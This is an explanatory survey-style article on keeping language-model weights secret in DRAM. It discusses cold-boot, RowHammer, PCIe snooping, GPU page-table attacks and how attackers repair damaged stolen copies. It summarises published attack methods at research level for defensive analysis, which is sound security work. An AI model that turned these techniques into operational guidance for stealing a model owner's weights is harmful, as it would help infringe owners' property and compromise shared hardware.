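# Protecting Model Weights from an Adversary Who Can Read All of DRAM but Has No Key

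## Why are a model's weights exposed in memory?

A trained neural network consists of an architecture, which fixes the kind and order of its calculations, and weights, the numbers that training adjusts until those calculations give useful results. Many architectures are public, so the weights are usually what an owner wants to keep secret. Whoever copies them can run the model or train it further at negligible cost, as Jain, Go and Mahajan point out in *CloakLM* (2026). Attacks that fool a model with misleading inputs also succeed far more often when the attacker knows the weights, as Zuo, Hua and colleagues note in *SEALing Neural Network Models in Encrypted Deep Learning Accelerators*.

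Encryption can protect a weight file on a disk or a network. A running model is harder to protect because the processor calculates with unencrypted weights and has to fetch them quickly. It nearly always fetches them from DRAM (dynamic random-access memory), the main memory outside the processor's own logic. If an adversary can read all of DRAM but has no key, whether a defence works depends on which data is in DRAM and which is elsewhere.

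### From the disk to the accelerator

A company might rent a server with a GPU and keep its weight file on an encrypted disk. At startup, the serving program reads the file through the operating system. The disk-encryption software decrypts the file with a key it holds in memory and passes on the plain contents. The disk's encryption doesn't protect this copy of the weights in memory. The key may be exposed too. Halderman, Schoen and colleagues (2008), in *Lest We Remember*, recovered the keys of BitLocker, FileVault and other disk-encryption products from the memory of ordinary PCs.

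The unencrypted weights now sit in host DRAM, the memory attached to the server's CPU. *InstantInfer* (2026) describes the traditional procedure, in which the system reads the model's tensors (the arrays that hold its weights) from disk into host memory one by one and then copies them to GPU memory. On data-centre GPUs, this is high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which is much faster than host DRAM but is also made of DRAM chips, stacked beside the processor.

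The host's copy of the weights tends to stay in memory after the transfer. Operating systems keep recently read files in spare memory, called the page cache, to avoid reading them from disk again. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) reports this effect for Qwen3-8B, an open model with 16.38 GB of weights. The serving engine started in about 11 seconds from either a network file system or local storage, because the page cache still held the weights from the first read. With the cache empty, raw reads ran at 34.7 MB/s from the network and 130 MB/s from local storage. At those speeds, reading the file would take roughly eight minutes from the network or two minutes from local storage, so operators have good reason to keep the cached copy.

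A server can therefore hold two unencrypted copies of the weights. The operating system may drop the copy in host DRAM when it needs the space. Jain and colleagues explain that the copy in HBM stays for as long as the service runs, and that the GPU reads it on every pass through the model without changing it.

The weights stay in memory for speed. A language model produces its output one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and according to *Who Needs DRAM?* (2026), the processor must read all the weights for each token. Some large models use only a fraction of their weights for any one token, but that fraction changes from token to token, so all the weights must be quickly accessible. NVIDIA gives its Rubin GPU a peak of 22 TB/s from high-bandwidth memory (HBM) and at most 256 GB/s over the link to the host. Reading 16 GB takes about 0.7 milliseconds from HBM and over 60 milliseconds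 over the link. Fetching the weights from the host for every token, so that none remain in HBM, would therefore slow the model down more than eightyfold, even without counting the time needed for decryption.

Some GPUs offer a confidential-computing mode that encrypts data transferred from the host. Jain and colleagues report that on NVIDIA's Hopper and Blackwell GPUs, the weights still end up in HBM as plaintext, with access controls restricting who may read them. Hardware that encrypts DRAM itself also exists, but it has its own drawbacks, including leaks.

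### Why the weights do not fit on the chip

Someone who reads DRAM does not see the registers and caches inside the processor. Keeping the weights there would solve the problem, if there were room. A model with 8 billion weights, stored at 16 bits (2 bytes) each, needs

8 × 10⁹ × 2 bytes = 16 × 10⁹ bytes = 16 GB.

According to NVIDIA's *Tuning CUDA Applications for Blackwell GPU Architecture*, the largest cache on a Blackwell GPU holds 126 MB. That is less than one per cent of the model's size. Each streaming multiprocessor, the unit that does the calculating, adds 256 KB of registers and up to 256 KB of local cache. Even 224 of these Blackwell units, the number Rubin has, would add only about 115 MB. The total of about 240 MB could hold one weight in 66. The B200, a Blackwell GPU, has up to 180 GB of HBM, enough to hold the whole model eleven times.

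A few companies have tried to do without DRAM. Groq built a chip that keeps all its data in SRAM, the fast but bulky memory used in caches. Each chip has roughly 230 MB, so our 8-billion-weight model would need about 70 of them. *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026) gives a figure of 576 chips in about nine racks for a 70-billion-weight Llama model. *Challenges and Research Directions for Large Language Model Inference Hardware* (Ma and Patterson, 2026) reports that Groq and Cerebras, another company that tried this, both had to add external DRAM later.

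A 256-bit key takes up only 32 bytes, so it easily fits on a chip that has no room for the model. Most ways of protecting weights in DRAM rely on this difference in size, whether or not their designers use the word "key".

### How DRAM holds a bit, and loses it

A DRAM cell consists of a capacitor, which stores charge, and a transistor, which connects the capacitor to a wire. A full capacitor represents one value of a bit and an empty one the other. The cells form a grid, and all the cells in a row share a control wire called the wordline. Raising the wordline's voltage opens the whole row, and the charges flow into a row buffer. The buffer senses them as ones and zeros and writes them back, because reading drains the cells. *Flipping Bits in Memory Without Accessing Them* (Kim, Daly and colleagues, 2014) describes an example memory in which each row holds 8 KB, enough for 4,096 16-bit weights.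 A 16 GB model would fill about two million of these rows.

DRAM capacitors leak charge, so the memory controller, a circuit usually located on the processor, has every row read and rewritten at regular intervals. This is called refresh. The interval is 64 milliseconds for DDR3, the generation of memory that Kim and colleagues tested, and 32 milliseconds for GDDR6, the memory on many workstation GPUs.

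These intervals leave a wide safety margin, since most cells hold their charge far longer. Halderman and colleagues cut the power to six PCs made between 1999 and 2007 and measured how fast the memory contents faded. At normal operating temperature, the fastest machine lost everything in about 2.5 seconds and the slowest in about 35. Newer memory generally faded sooner. When they cooled the memory to around −50 °C with an upturned can of compressed-air duster, fewer than one per cent of bits had typically decayed after ten minutes. The decay was also largely predictable. Most cells drifted to a fixed "ground state", one or zero depending on the wiring, in much the same order each time. Only a very small number decayed to different values in different runs.

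Activity in nearby rows can also make cells leak charge, an effect called RowHammer. When a program repeatedly opens and closes the same row, the switching of its wordline makes some cells in nearby rows leak faster, and a cell that loses too much charge before its next refresh changes value. Kim and colleagues produced such errors in 110 of the 129 memory modules they tested, with as few as 139,000 accesses to a row. A row can open and close about once every 50 nanoseconds, or some 1.28 million times between refreshes, so a program can reach that count well before the next refresh. At most about one in 1,700 cells was susceptible. Kim and colleagues suspected electrical coupling between neighbouring wires, among other causes, but said they could not determine the mechanism without examining the chips at device level.

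Manufacturers have since added countermeasures that detect frequently accessed rows and refresh their neighbours early, but these have not ended the problem. In *GPUThor*, Lin, Qu and colleagues (2026) caused between 72,000 and 377,000 bit flips per gigabyte in the GDDR6 memory of four NVIDIA GPUs with error correction switched off.

### Virtual addresses and page tables

Each program refers to memory by its own virtual addresses rather than by bank and row. The operating system and the processor translate these into physical addresses one page at a time. A page is a fixed-size block, commonly 4 KB, and the page table records which physical page each virtual page maps to. To translate an address, the processor keeps the last 12 bits, which give the position within a 4 KB page, and looks up the rest in the table. Pages that are adjacent in a program's virtual memory may therefore be far apart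 in DRAM.

Virtual memory also lets a program treat a file as if it were already in memory. The *DeepServe* (2025) serving system loads weight files this way. It assigns virtual addresses to each whole file. The first access to a missing page causes a page fault, and the operating system then reads the data from disk.

For 16 GB of weights, the page table needs about 3.9 million entries with 4 KB pages, or around 7,600 with the 2 MB pages that many systems also support. Someone who copies the raw contents of DRAM gets the pages in physical order and, in principle, needs the table to put them back in the program's order. But serving software tends to request memory in large contiguous regions, so, as Jain and colleagues argue, the physical order already reveals much of the model's structure. The table itself is also normally stored in DRAM, where the attacker can copy it too. Lin and colleagues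 describe attackers who use RowHammer to alter a GPU's page tables, which they could not do if the tables were stored only on the chip.

### Ciphers, keys and entropy

A cipher is a method for turning readable data (plaintext) into unreadable data (ciphertext) and back. It also takes a key, a string of bits that selects one of an enormous number of possible scramblings. AES, the standard cipher for disks and memory, uses keys of 128, 192 or 256 bits.

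In 1883 the cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs wrote that a system should remain secure even if the enemy knows everything about it except the key, and cryptographers still follow this rule. Methods are hard to keep secret because engineers change jobs, attackers take products apart, and researchers publish. An owner can also replace a stolen key much faster than they can redesign a system whose method has leaked. So anyone judging a published scheme for protecting weights has to assume that the attacker has read the paper.

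The key can be any secret the owner needs to recover the original weights, not only a cipher key. It could be the list of flipped positions if a defence flips some of the bits in the stored weights, or the order of the shuffle if a defence shuffles them. Researchers often call such methods obfuscation, and these methods generally lack the kind of security argument that supports a good cipher.

How good a secret is depends on how hard it is to guess, and entropy measures this in bits. A fair coin toss has one bit of entropy. For a toss that comes up heads with probability p, the entropy is

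H = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂ (1 − p),

so a coin that lands heads nine times in ten has only about 0.47 bits. An attacker cares more about the chance that the single best guess is right, and min-entropy measures that: it is −log₂ of the probability of the likeliest outcome, about 0.15 bits for the same coin. The gap matters for keys. A key made from 256 tosses of a fair coin has 256 bits of entropy by either measure. With the biased coin the ordinary entropy is about 120 bits, which sounds respectable, but the min-entropy is only 39. An attacker who simply guesses "all heads" is right about once in 500 billion tries, where the fair coin would give odds of one in 2²⁵⁶.

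Entropy also depends on the observer. Once a coin has landed, it has no entropy for someone who can see it, however random the toss was.

In *EIM-TRNG*, Zhou, Almalky and colleagues (2025) proposed using RowHammer to flip bits in stored weights. They claimed that randomness embedded in the data itself is safer than a temporary key or a buffer, which an adversary could observe or extract. They also claimed that even an adversary who could read every bit in DRAM would find only obfuscated data and could not feasibly reconstruct the weights.

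## What does an adversary with full DRAM visibility see, and how is that view obtained?

An attacker with full DRAM visibility can read every bit in DRAM. Papers make different assumptions about how often the attacker reads, whether they can also write, whether they see when the processor uses each address, and what they already knew about the model. A defence that works against one paper's attacker can therefore fail against another's.

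### Defining the adversary

A snapshot is a single copy of memory, and a trace is a series of copies or a continuous recording. If the weights sit in memory unprotected, a snapshot is enough, because they don't change while the model runs. A trace becomes valuable when a defence keeps changing what it stores. Some schemes scramble the weights again every few rounds with a fresh secret, so that no secret is worth much for long. An attacker who saves every version ends up with many differently scrambled copies of the same weights and can compare them. Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Security Boundary of Obfuscation-based On-Device LLM Protection*, give their attacker this ability. (They are not the group behind EIM-TRNG.)

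Copying a 48 GB snapshot out of a GPU takes about 45 seconds, according to Jain and colleagues. Intermediate results change many times in that period, so the snapshot mixes older and newer ones. The weights are copied intact unless the defence moves them during the copying.

An attacker who can also write to DRAM can alter a page table to reach memory that was closed to them, or restore old data. *SeDA* (Xuan, Wang and colleagues, 2025) presents an AI accelerator designed to withstand an attacker who can both read and change its memory. Such accelerators usually store a message authentication code with each block of data. This is a short tag that the chip computes with a secret key and checks when it reads the block back. An 8-byte tag for every 64 bytes adds 12.5 per cent to the memory traffic. The tags reveal tampering but don't protect against an attacker who only reads.

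In a copied memory image, a byte's position corresponds to its physical address, so the attacker gets addresses along with contents. The copy doesn't include the order and timing of the processor's accesses, but someone who listens on the memory bus, the wires between processor and DRAM, gets those too. According to *Neural Network Model Extraction Attacks in Edge Devices by Hearing Architectural Hints* (2019), such a listener obtains the type (read or write), address and time of every access. From these, the listener can work out how much data each GPU program reads and writes, and how soon a later program reads back what an earlier one wrote. Each layer of a network reads the output of a layer before it, so the pattern gives clues to how the layers connect, even when the data is encrypted.

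The attacker's prior knowledge matters as much as the view of DRAM. Jain and colleagues assume that the attacker knows the architecture and has at least one input with its correct output, which is enough to check a guess. Zhou, Almalky and colleagues tested EIM-TRNG against an attacker with 1 per cent of the training data. The attacker in Zhou, Li and colleagues' study typically has less data than that, collected by querying the model, but also has the public base model that the owner fine-tuned. The base model is probably the most useful of these, because fine-tuned weights stay correlated with the originals. The attacker therefore starts with a rough copy of the secret weights and can use it to work out where each scrambled piece belongs.

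A fair test of the EIM-TRNG claim therefore needs an adversary who reads all of DRAM, with physical addresses, and never writes to it. They may take one snapshot or many. They have read the paper, know the architecture, and may well have the public base model and a little training data. Seeing access times is an additional capability, since a copy of memory doesn't include them.

### What "no key" means

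An attacker who reads all of DRAM also reads every key in it, so "no key" must mean that the owner keeps all key material, including any list of flipped bits or page map, outside DRAM. The condition is stricter if the attacker records a trace, because the key material must then stay out of DRAM for the whole recording, including when software generates it or loads it onto the chip.

The secret can stay on the chip, in registers, SRAM or fuses (tiny switches that hold a number permanently). Xuan and colleagues assume that nobody can directly observe or tamper with the inside of their accelerator, and exclude attacks that measure its power consumption or electromagnetic emissions. Any design that uses an ordinary processor needs some assumption like this, because the processor has to hold the real weights, at least briefly, to calculate with them.

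The owner's processor recovers the weights from the contents of DRAM and the data it keeps on the chip. The attacker can read the same DRAM and, by Kerckhoffs's principle, is assumed to know the recovery method, so they lack only the data that never leaves the chip.

DRAM also holds more than weights. Jain and colleagues point out that a copy of GPU memory includes the activations, the intermediate results that pass from layer to layer. These can give the weights away. A linear layer multiplies its inputs X by its weights W to give XW. Suppose the attacker finds both X and XW unencrypted in memory, and collects as many linearly independent inputs as the layer is wide. Then X is a square matrix with an inverse, and

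W = X⁻¹(XW).

Encrypting only W would then do little to protect it. For a layer 4,096 inputs wide, a text of 4,096 tokens (roughly 3,000 words) could supply enough rows to solve for W, although rounding would make the result approximate. A defence against full DRAM visibility also has to protect the activations, or at least those on one side of this equation.

### Four published threat models

The table compares four threat models in which the attacker has no key. One comes from work on trusted execution environments (TEEs), areas of a processor that the hardware isolates even from the machine's operator. A TEE is too small and slow to run a whole language model, so in the designs that Zhou, Li and colleagues study, it does only the light calculations. An ordinary GPU does the large matrix multiplications with altered weights, and the TEE corrects the results.

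| Work | Attacker | What the attacker can read | What stays out of reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhou, Almalky and colleagues (EIM-TRNG) | A malicious co-tenant, or someone using a compromised driver or kernel module | In the formal model, the pages that hold weights, and their locations. In the comparison with other schemes, all of DRAM | The positions of the unpredictable flips, the internal mapping, and a 256-bit secret in on-chip SRAM |
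| Jain and colleagues (CloakLM) | An outsider in the same data centre: a neighbouring host, a GPU on the same network, or someone with physical access | Raw GPU memory or raw bus traffic | The page map, and the serving host's own software |
| Zhou, Li and colleagues (TEE partition) | The owner of the device | Everything outside the TEE, each time the secret changes | The inside of the TEE, including hardware side channels |
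| Xuan and colleagues (SeDA) | Anyone outside the accelerator chip | All off-chip memory and buses, with the power to alter them | The inside of the chip, including power and electromagnetic measurements |

The EIM-TRNG paper describes two attackers. The one in its formal threat model has "partial low-level system access" and can find the physical pages that hold the weights and inspect their encoded contents without needing full root access. When Zhou, Almalky and colleagues compare EIM-TRNG with other random number generators, they instead make their claim for an adversary with "full DRAM visibility", and in the conclusion for one with full access to the DRAM content.

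An attacker who sees only the encoded weight pages may be unable to recover the weights, but one who sees all of DRAM also sees the page tables, any leftover copies of the original weights, and any list of flips that passed through memory. The EIM-TRNG procedure begins by writing the original, unencrypted page into a DRAM row, so an attacker with a trace from that moment would have the unprotected weights. Zhou, Almalky and colleagues didn't test this stronger attacker. Their attacker had only the obfuscated model from memory and tried to retrain it with 1 per cent of the data.

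The formal model is also a little odd, because an attacker with a compromised kernel module would have more than a partial view. On an ordinary operating system, a kernel module runs with the kernel's full privileges and can read page tables and practically everything else.

Jain and colleagues state their limits more carefully. They exclude attackers who can read the mapping from virtual to physical pages, and say such attackers can defeat any defence that only rearranges the layout in software. They aim to make recovery cost more than training an equivalent model from scratch. They evaluate attacks on the host link and on copied GPU memory, but not attacks from a neighbouring GPU.

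The device owner in the TEE work comes closest to the adversary that the EIM-TRNG claim requires. This attacker records everything on the untrusted side, over many changes of the secret, and knows the public base model. However, Zhou, Li and colleagues assume an "honest-but-curious" attacker, who watches and calculates but doesn't interfere with the protocol.

Xuan and colleagues give their attacker the widest access, since it can change memory as well as read it. They can allow this because their design relies on AES with a key that stays on the chip, rather than on the attacker failing to find a page table or a base model.

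### Recording the traffic between host and GPU

In most servers the weights reach the GPU over PCIe, the standard link between a computer's main processor and its add-on cards. In *Hermes Attack*, Zhu, Cheng and colleagues (2020) stole complete models from this link without reading DRAM.

Zhu and colleagues considered a company that sells devices containing its private model. The customer keeps the device on its premises, where an employee might want to copy the model to avoid paying the licence fee. The researchers assumed that the host and the GPU were each well protected, for instance with disk encryption and a TEE on the host. They attacked only the unencrypted traffic between the two, which they recorded with a commercial protocol analyser.

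The recording was harder to interpret than to obtain, because NVIDIA didn't document the relevant commands, packets arrived out of order, and only 1 to 2 per cent of the millions of packets were useful. Zhu and colleagues first ran models they already knew, to build a database that matched the GPU programs in the traffic to layer types. Then they recorded the victim model processing a single image. They rebuilt the model in 5 to 17 minutes, with the same architecture and weights.

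The experiments used three NVIDIA cards (the GeForce GT 730, GTX 1080 Ti and RTX 2080 Ti) and three image classifiers. On 10,000 test images, the copies were exactly as accurate as the originals. Jain and colleagues later reproduced the result in emulation for a small two-class image classifier. They had no PCIe recording hardware, so they logged the transfers in software and generated the packets from the log.

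This attack exposed the whole model but not all of memory. It works only if the weights cross the link while the attacker is recording. In a language-model server, this happens mostly at startup, because the weights stay in GPU memory afterwards. The attacker has to have the analyser in place before startup or find a way to make the server restart.

Whether the attacker could also have taken the keys depends on how the owner delivers them. A key that the host sends to the GPU in the clear would be in the recording along with the weights. If the GPU received encrypted weights and already had the key on the chip, the recording would contain only ciphertext. *DeepSteal* (Rakin, Chowdhuryy and colleagues, 2021) briefly notes that encrypting the traffic can mitigate this kind of attack.

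### Copying GPU memory

The cold-boot attack of Halderman and colleagues gives a snapshot of nearly everything in the host's own DRAM, including keys. Jain and colleagues rely on an attack they call TunnelS, which they say lets a neighbouring host copy GPU memory over idle PCIe bandwidth without running code on the victim's machine.

They cite *TunneLs for Bootlegging* (Zhang, Allen and colleagues, 2023), whose main attack is a different one. Zhang and colleagues studied Multi-Instance GPU, an NVIDIA feature that divides one GPU among several customers, and found that the customers' partitions still share a small cache of recent page-table lookups. A program in one partition can slow down the lookups of a program in another, and two cooperating programs can use the delays as a signal. On a commercial cloud platform, the signal carried up to 31 kilobits per second with about 99.8 per cent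 accuracy.

At that speed, sending 16 GB of weights would take 48 days. The attacker would also need a program on the victim's side that could already read the weights and would send them. A 256-bit key would take about eight milliseconds to send, so a channel like this is a much greater danger to keys than to weights.

Zhang and colleagues used a research tool to copy whole GPU memories. They added a function to NVIDIA's official driver that uses the GPU's copy engines to send the contents of any range of physical addresses over PCIe to the host, which saves them in a file. This gives full visibility, but it requires control of the driver on the machine that contains the GPU, which a neighbouring host doesn't have.

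Jain and colleagues argue that modifying a driver is consistent with their trusted host because the user-facing software stays the same. That is hard to accept, since their threat model lists GPU drivers as trusted. The technique shows what an attacker can do with a complete copy of GPU memory, but not that an outsider can get one.

Jain and colleagues used the technique in experiments on unprotected servers with L40S GPUs. For Llama 3.1 with 8 billion weights, about 91 per cent of the virtual address ranges lay in contiguous physical pages. They grouped neighbouring physical pages into segments and tried different orders until the model reproduced a known correct output. They could reconstruct models of up to 11 GB in about eight hours.

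They had to search because their attacker has no page map. Zhang and colleagues found the map in the copied memory, which contained the page tables of every running GPU program. The tables' regular structure made them easy to extract, and the researchers could then find the physical location of any virtual address. They also found that GPU programs generally use 2 MB pages, which keeps the tables short. An attacker who read the tables wouldn't need eight hours of guessing to put the pages in order.

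Zhang and colleagues worked with older GPUs than the L40S, but NVIDIA probably hasn't moved the page tables onto the chip since then. An outsider who has the raw bytes of GPU memory but no page map therefore either has an incomplete copy or hasn't looked for the tables. CloakLM's defence may still slow down an attacker with an incomplete copy.

The same copy would include any key in GPU memory. Anyone who controls the host's driver can normally read the host's DRAM too, so only keys held in a TEE or inside a chip would be safe from them.

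### Inferring weights from bit flips

RowHammer can leak data as well as damage it. Whether a vulnerable DRAM cell flips depends partly on the bits directly above and below it. A cell that holds 0 is likely to flip if both of those neighbours hold 1, and unlikely to flip otherwise. An attacker can exploit this if their own row lies between two rows with copies of the victim's data. They hammer, check whether their own cell flipped, and infer the victim's bit, without directly reading the victim's memory or changing it.

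Rakin and colleagues used this effect to steal weights from the main memory of a computer that runs a neural network for other users. The attacker runs a program without special privileges on the same machine. They know the architecture and the size of each layer, and have up to 10 per cent of the labelled training data, but can't see the model's outputs.

The leak is slow and incomplete. VGG-11, one of the four image classifiers in the study, has 1,056 million bits when each weight takes 8 bits, so an attacker who recovered 90 per cent of them would still be missing nearly 106 million. Rakin and colleagues filled the gaps by training. The leaked bits limit the values that a weight can have. If the attacker knows the top three bits of an 8-bit weight, for example, only 32 of the 256 possible values remain, and they are consecutive. During training, a penalty pulls each weight towards the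 middle of its range, and the small set of training data adjusts it further.

When the victim was a deep residual network, the resulting surrogate models (the attacker's working copies) reached over 90 per cent accuracy on CIFAR-10, a standard test with ten classes of small images. Rakin and colleagues also used a surrogate to design misleading images that cut the victim's accuracy to 1 or 2 per cent, about as low as an attacker with the real weights could get it. Knowing the most significant bit of each weight was enough for this attack.

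So a partial view can be nearly as useful as a full one if the attacker has some training data. It can also be enough to recover a key. Rakin and colleagues took the basic leak from RAMBleed, an earlier attack that recovered RSA keys, but had to speed it up considerably to get weights in bulk. A 256-bit key is about four million times smaller than VGG-11, so an attacker who can steal a useful share of the weights this way could plausibly steal a whole key, provided the key is in DRAM and they can get it placed next to their own row.

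*DeepSteal* is also the most likely explanation for the word "partial" in the EIM-TRNG threat model. Zhou, Almalky and colleagues cite it as an example of the attacks they want to stop, and Rakin is a co-author of both papers. An attacker who can infer some of the bits in the weight pages is a reasonable opponent for such a scheme, but is much weaker than an adversary who can read all of DRAM.

### From flipped bits to full access

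An attacker can also gain a full view of DRAM by using RowHammer to change a page table. If a flipped bit redirects an entry to a physical page that holds another page table, the attacker can edit that second table. They can then map any memory and read it normally.

Lin and colleagues did this in *GPUThor* as an ordinary user who can run programs on an NVIDIA GPU. Attackers also open decoy rows to divert the memory's built-in RowHammer countermeasures. Earlier GPU attacks opened the decoys as often as the rows that do the damage, which wasted much of the time between refreshes. *GPUThor* opens the damaging rows more often than the decoys. With error correction off, the exploit took 0.6 to 1.2 minutes from start to finish on each of four workstation cards. On one of them, the RTX A6000, the same exploit took almost 22 hours with the older hammering method.

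NVIDIA recommends switching on error-correcting code (ECC) as the main protection. Lin and colleagues inferred that it adds one byte to every 16 bytes of data, which is enough to correct one wrong bit or detect two, but three wrong bits can be mistaken for one. In four banks of an A6000 with ECC on, they caused 94 errors that the GPU detected but couldn't correct. They also caused one three-bit error that the GPU treated as a single-bit error, and its attempted correction made a fourth bit wrong.

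The triple error was enough for full access. The detected errors were useful too, because the GPU kept running for about 10 milliseconds before it shut the programs down. Preparation took around four days, and the attack itself took under two minutes. The attack gave read and write access to arbitrary GPU memory and then root access to the host. The detected errors led to root access only if the host had switched off its IOMMU, the unit that limits which parts of host memory a GPU can reach, while the triple error worked either way.

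Root access gives an attacker a full view of DRAM and also lets them inspect running programs, including the contents of their registers. A key that ordinary software keeps in a CPU register would be safe from someone who only reads DRAM, but not from an attacker with root access. A key inside a TEE or a dedicated encryption circuit is more likely to stay secret.

The attack has not yet worked on the hardware that runs most large models. Lin and colleagues got no bit flips on the HBM GPUs or newer GDDR6 cards they tested.

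Where the attack works, keys in GPU memory are no safer than weights. *GPUBreach*, published earlier in 2026, used altered page tables to access other programs' GPU memory and took secret keys from cuPQC, NVIDIA's library for quantum-resistant cryptography. Security Affairs' *GPUBreach exploit uses GPU memory bit-flips to achieve full system takeover* quotes the researchers as saying that the keys leak while in GPU DRAM, for instance during a key exchange, and that the researchers also extracted the weights of language models.

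## How much of a model must stay hidden for the theft to fail?

An attacker who reads DRAM without the key usually ends up with a damaged or incomplete copy of the weights. Whether the theft has failed depends on what the attacker wanted the copy for. A single wrong weight is a failure if they needed an exact copy, but the model may still work as well as the original.

### Four goals of model theft

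*High Accuracy and High Fidelity Extraction of Neural Networks* (Jagielski, Carlini and colleagues, 2019) classifies model thefts by how closely the copy must match the original. The paper studies attackers who can only query the model, but its categories apply just as well to an attacker who reads memory.

The most demanding goal is exact extraction: the same architecture and the same value for every weight. Functionally equivalent extraction allows different weights, as long as the copy gives the same output for every possible input. In fidelity extraction, the copy has to agree with the original, mistakes included, on the kinds of input the attacker cares about. Task accuracy extraction only requires correct answers. For a classifier, with O the original, C the copy and y the correct label for a random input x, the last two goals are to maximise

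fidelity = Pr[C(x) = O(x)] and accuracy = Pr[C(x) = y].

A thief who wants to avoid a licence fee only needs a copy that does the task accurately, but one who plans to fool the owner's model with misleading inputs needs fidelity, meaning a copy whose outputs match the original's, because inputs designed on the copy have to work on the original.

Keeping an attacker from extracting the exact weights can still leave a model unprotected, because different weights can produce the same outputs. If the owner reorders the neurons inside a network and reorders their incoming and outgoing weights to match, nearly every stored matrix changes but the outputs stay the same. An attacker who stole this version would lack the original matrices but have a model that works just as well.

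EIM-TRNG claims that an adversary can't feasibly reconstruct the weights, but that claim is about exact extraction. The attacker in Zhou, Li and colleagues' study wants only a surrogate that performs about as well as the victim, and most owners have more to fear from this attacker.

### A slightly damaged copy

In *DeepFreeze*, Won, Chatterjee and colleagues (2021) stole models from a Raspberry Pi hosting a small accelerator, the Intel Neural Compute Stick 2. Intel's software can keep the model file encrypted, but it has to decrypt the architecture and weights into the Pi's main memory before loading them onto the stick. The paper calls this memory SRAM, but a Raspberry Pi's main memory is SDRAM, a type of DRAM, so this was a cold-boot snapshot of the kind Halderman and colleagues took from PCs.

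The researchers cooled the memory with an air duster, restarted the Pi with their own software and copied what was left, using equipment that cost less than $10. They recovered 99.96 per cent of the data at −30 °C, 99 per cent at −20 °C and 62 per cent at −10 °C. If these are percentages of bits, 62 per cent is not much better than the 50 per cent expected from random guessing.

At −30 °C, 0.04 per cent of the weights came out wrong. The paper's error rates for single bits imply only about a tenth as many damaged weights, so the figures are somewhat inconsistent, but the damage was slight either way. Repeating the attack five times and taking a majority vote didn't help, because the errors mostly fell in the same places. Halderman and colleagues had found the same regularity in how PC memory decays.

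Some repairs needed no training. The architecture file is structured text, so the researchers could correct its errors with a syntax checker and a dictionary, and they recovered it every time. They treated any weight outside the range −5 to 5, or closer to zero than 0.00001, as damaged, and halved or doubled it until it looked plausible.

They tried this 100 times on each of six small image classifiers trained on CIFAR-10. The copies lost at most 0.5 per cent of the original accuracy, so a copy of a network with 80 per cent accuracy would have at least 79.6 per cent. They also measured fidelity for one network, and 97.66 per cent of misleading images fooled both the original and the copy. The copies were much worse for reconstructing typical training images, because even a few errors disrupted the reconstruction.

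So exact extraction failed, while the two goals that matter most to a thief succeeded almost completely.

Won and colleagues then tried the higher error rates that earlier cold-boot attacks had produced, in which 1 per cent of ones turn into zeros and 0.1 per cent of zeros turn into ones. At these rates, roughly one 32-bit weight in six has at least one wrong bit. The copies lost up to 70 per cent of their accuracy.

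To repair the damaged copies, the researchers used distillation, which trains one network to match the output probabilities of another. The attacker runs images through the victim's device, which works normally again after a restart, and trains the damaged copy on the results. With 10,000 unlabelled images from a different dataset, the better of two versions of this method cut the loss to between 3 and 8 per cent.

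The damaged weights still seem to have helped the attacker a lot. With a tenth of the CIFAR-10 training data, three of the repaired networks ended up 4 to 7 per cent below the original, while the same architectures trained from scratch on that much data were 34 to 36 per cent below. The paper's entries for the other three networks seem to mix units. Some of this advantage may come from the victim's outputs rather than the stolen weights, because training from scratch apparently used only the labels.

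Fidelity recovered less well than accuracy. After the repair, 82 to 89 per cent of misleading images carried over, depending on how strongly the researchers had altered them.

### Why random errors do less harm than chosen ones

How much damage a flipped bit does depends on the number format. Many language models use bfloat16, which stores a weight as a sign bit s, eight exponent bits that form a number e, and seven mantissa bits m:

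x = (−1)^s × 2^(e − 127) × 1.m

*RangeGuard* (Ko, Yeon and colleagues, 2026) describes how flipping one bit of a floating-point number x changes its value. Flipping the sign bit turns x into −x, and flipping a mantissa bit changes x by at most half its size. Flipping exponent bit p, counting from zero, multiplies or divides x by 2 to the power 2^p, which is a factor of 2¹²⁸ for the top exponent bit. A weight of 0.02 would change by at most 0.008 if a mantissa bit flipped, but could become about 7 × 10³⁶ if the top exponent bit flipped.

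The damage also depends on the direction of the flip. Changing an exponent bit from 0 to 1 makes the weight larger, possibly by an enormous factor, while changing one from 1 to 0 moves the weight towards zero, so the error can't exceed the weight's original size. In DeepFreeze, ones decayed to zeros about 30 times as often as zeros to ones. This probably kept most of the huge values out of the copies, and halving implausible weights handled the rest.

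Ko and colleagues flipped random bits in Llama-3.2-1B, a small language model, testing one bit position at a time. Flips in the sign and mantissa bits made no significant difference until about one in 100,000 of those bits was wrong. An average of 1.5 flips per trial in the top exponent bit reduced the model to near-guessing in 10 of 100 trials. These flips hit activations as well as weights, though, and the activations outnumbered the weights by about 150 to one, so the experiment shows more about errors during calculation than about errors in a stored model. In *Not All Errors Are Equal*, Huang, Di and Li (2026) also found that a few exponent bits cause most of the damage when language models use float16, a related format.

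Bit flips can do less damage to weights stored as integers than to weights stored as floating-point numbers. According to *From Arithmetic to Logic* (2026), the largest possible error grows exponentially with the number of bits in an integer, but doubly exponentially with the number of exponent bits in a floating-point number. A flip in an 8-bit integer, for example, can only change it to another of its 256 possible values.

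It is therefore only roughly true that networks tolerate random errors. They tolerate many small ones, because each neuron adds up a large number of weighted inputs and the errors tend to cancel. An owner who wants to ruin a stolen copy can choose errors that don't cancel. If the owner changes each weight i by a small amount δᵢ, the model's error changes by about

g₁δ₁ + g₂δ₂ + … + gₙδₙ,

where the gradient gᵢ measures how quickly the error rises as that weight increases. With random signs, 2,000 terms of equal size typically add up to about √2,000, or 45, times a single term. If the owner picks each sign so that the error rises, they add up to 2,000 times a single term. Picking the weights with the largest gradients widens the gap further.

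In *Enabling Secure in-Memory Neural Network Computing by Sparse Fast Gradient Encryption*, Cai, Chen and colleagues protect a model by altering the weights with the largest gradients on a validation dataset. They select up to 20 or 30 of these weights per layer and add or subtract a fixed amount, usually 0.1 or 0.2. The key lists the position of each altered weight and the sign of the change. For ResNet-101, an image classifier with about 44 million weights, altering 20 weights per layer cut accuracy on the ImageNet test from 77.38 to 0.144 per cent. Guessing among the 1,000 classes would score 0.1 per cent. At about 30 bits per altered weight, the key takes up less than 8 KB.

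The scheme is for chips that calculate inside non-volatile memory, which keeps its contents when the power is off. The chip restores each layer's real weights in that memory just before using them and alters them again afterwards. That protects against someone who steals the chip or takes one snapshot. If an owner used the same method in DRAM, an attacker with a trace could collect each layer as the processor restored it.

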